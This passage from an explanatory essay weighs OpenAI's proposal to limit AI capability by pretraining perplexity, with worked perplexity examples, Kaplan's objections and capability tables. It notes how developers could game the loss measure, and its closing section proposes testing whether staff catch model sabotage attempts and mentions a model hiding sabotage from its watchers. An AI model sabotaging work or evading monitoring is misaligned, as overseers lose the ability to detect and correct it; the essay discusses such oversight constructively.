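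This search doesn't require anyone to decide which humans set the standard, because one person who can do something a machine can't is enough to show that the machine lacks an ability. That person could be a toddler finding a toy or H.M. getting better at drawing in a mirror. A dog that follows a lost child's scent across a field also shows researchers something their robot can't do. People are the most useful examples because there are many of them, they can do many different things, and they can often say what they are trying to do.

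Looking only at human abilities would miss some that machines need and people don't. A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once, and the copies have to avoid undoing each other's work. No human has ever had to cooperate with copies of themselves, so comparing the model with a person would not reveal this requirement. McCarthy's method would reveal it, because it starts from the problems an agent will face.

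Chollet's rule is less reliable for deciding when the goal has been reached. "Easy for humans" again doesn't specify which humans, and people may fail to invent a harder test because they lack imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worry that ARC has become one more benchmark for companies to chase. That is a good reason to distrust headlines about a high score on any one version, but a weaker objection to the search for harder tests, because it requires researchers to replace each test once machines can pass it.

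### A limit "relative to people"

The same comparison can serve as a limit. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans.) They also proposed requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

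Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of text, so developers should use perplexity to track how well it predicts.

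Suppose two models read the sentence "The child climbed the ladder" one word at a time. Before each word, each model gives a probability to every word that might come next. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the words that did. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

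| Next word | Model A: probability | Surprisal | Model B: probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | 1/16 | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| climbed | 1/16 | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| ladder | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **3** | | **2** |

The average surprisal is the model's loss, and its perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss. Model A has a perplexity of 8 (2³), which is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Model B has a perplexity of 4, so it is the better predictor. Real tests use far more text and usually count tokens instead of words.

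Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These figures must be losses, since perplexity can't be lower than 1. A lab that accepted a limit would promise not to train a model that scored below it until people became better at understanding and monitoring AI.

### Kaplan's reply

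Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

First, the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model is rewarded for things like solving problems and writing working code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

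| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Faisal reports that Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but not the most. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because anyone who wants to limit AI needs to know the most a model can do.

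Other evidence supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among reasoning models with publicly available weights and the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

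Kaplan also objected that developers could easily game the measure by making a model's loss look worse than it should. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero. In a milder version, model B's developers could cut the probability it gives to "ladder" from 1/2 to one in a million. Its perplexity on the sentence would jump from 4 to about 106, though it might be just as good at tasks that don't involve ladders. Auditors would probably notice such crude tricks, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler ones exist.

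The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". According to Larsen and colleagues, he had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining.

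### What OpenAI's proposal specifies

| Part of a specification | What OpenAI has stated | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| People | "People" | Which people, and whether they may use AI |
| Competences | Predicting text, and other measurements | What the other measurements are |
| Conditions | Before reinforcement learning | A text and a way of dividing it that all labs share |
| Combining rule | Average the surprisal | How to combine perplexity with the other measurements |
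| Threshold | Should depend on whether people can monitor the models | The number |

The strangest omission is a comparison with people, since the purpose is to limit AI "relative to people". Perplexity compares a model's predictions with a text. A person could try to predict the same text, but the result would show only who was better at guessing words. So we can't tell from Model B's perplexity of 4 how much smarter it is than people.

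It is also unclear what would count as growth in human abilities. A programmer with an AI assistant can do much more than one without. If that counts as growth, a company could help loosen the limit on its next model by selling a better assistant. But excluding all such help would also be odd because, as Dietrich and colleagues observe, people have always relied on tools and each other.

The conditions would be easier to settle. Labs measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so a loss of 0.8 at one company may not be comparable to 0.8 at another. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts.

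The threshold has no number yet, and Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that labs comply. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The proposal indeed sets no limits yet, but it is reasonable to discuss how to measure something before deciding how much of it to allow.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity despite its faults, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the rules later. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit and then advance suddenly when it ended. Their support makes sense even though perplexity would be useless as a definition of human-level AI, because a limit can slow development without showing whether a system is human-level.

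The proposal's most promising idea is that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A lab could test this by having a model attempt sabotage in 100 trials and requiring its monitoring staff to catch at least 99 of the attempts. This test still compares a machine with people, but it specifies which people (the lab's own staff, with their usual tools) and which skill (noticing sabotage). According to Faisal, Kaplan's alternative would similarly have labs test directly whether models can evade monitoring, measure their overall capability after all training, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the labs and check the results. None of these measurements requires anyone to decide whether a model is smarter than people in general. A model that can't find a toy in a box might still be able to hide sabotage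 from the people watching it.
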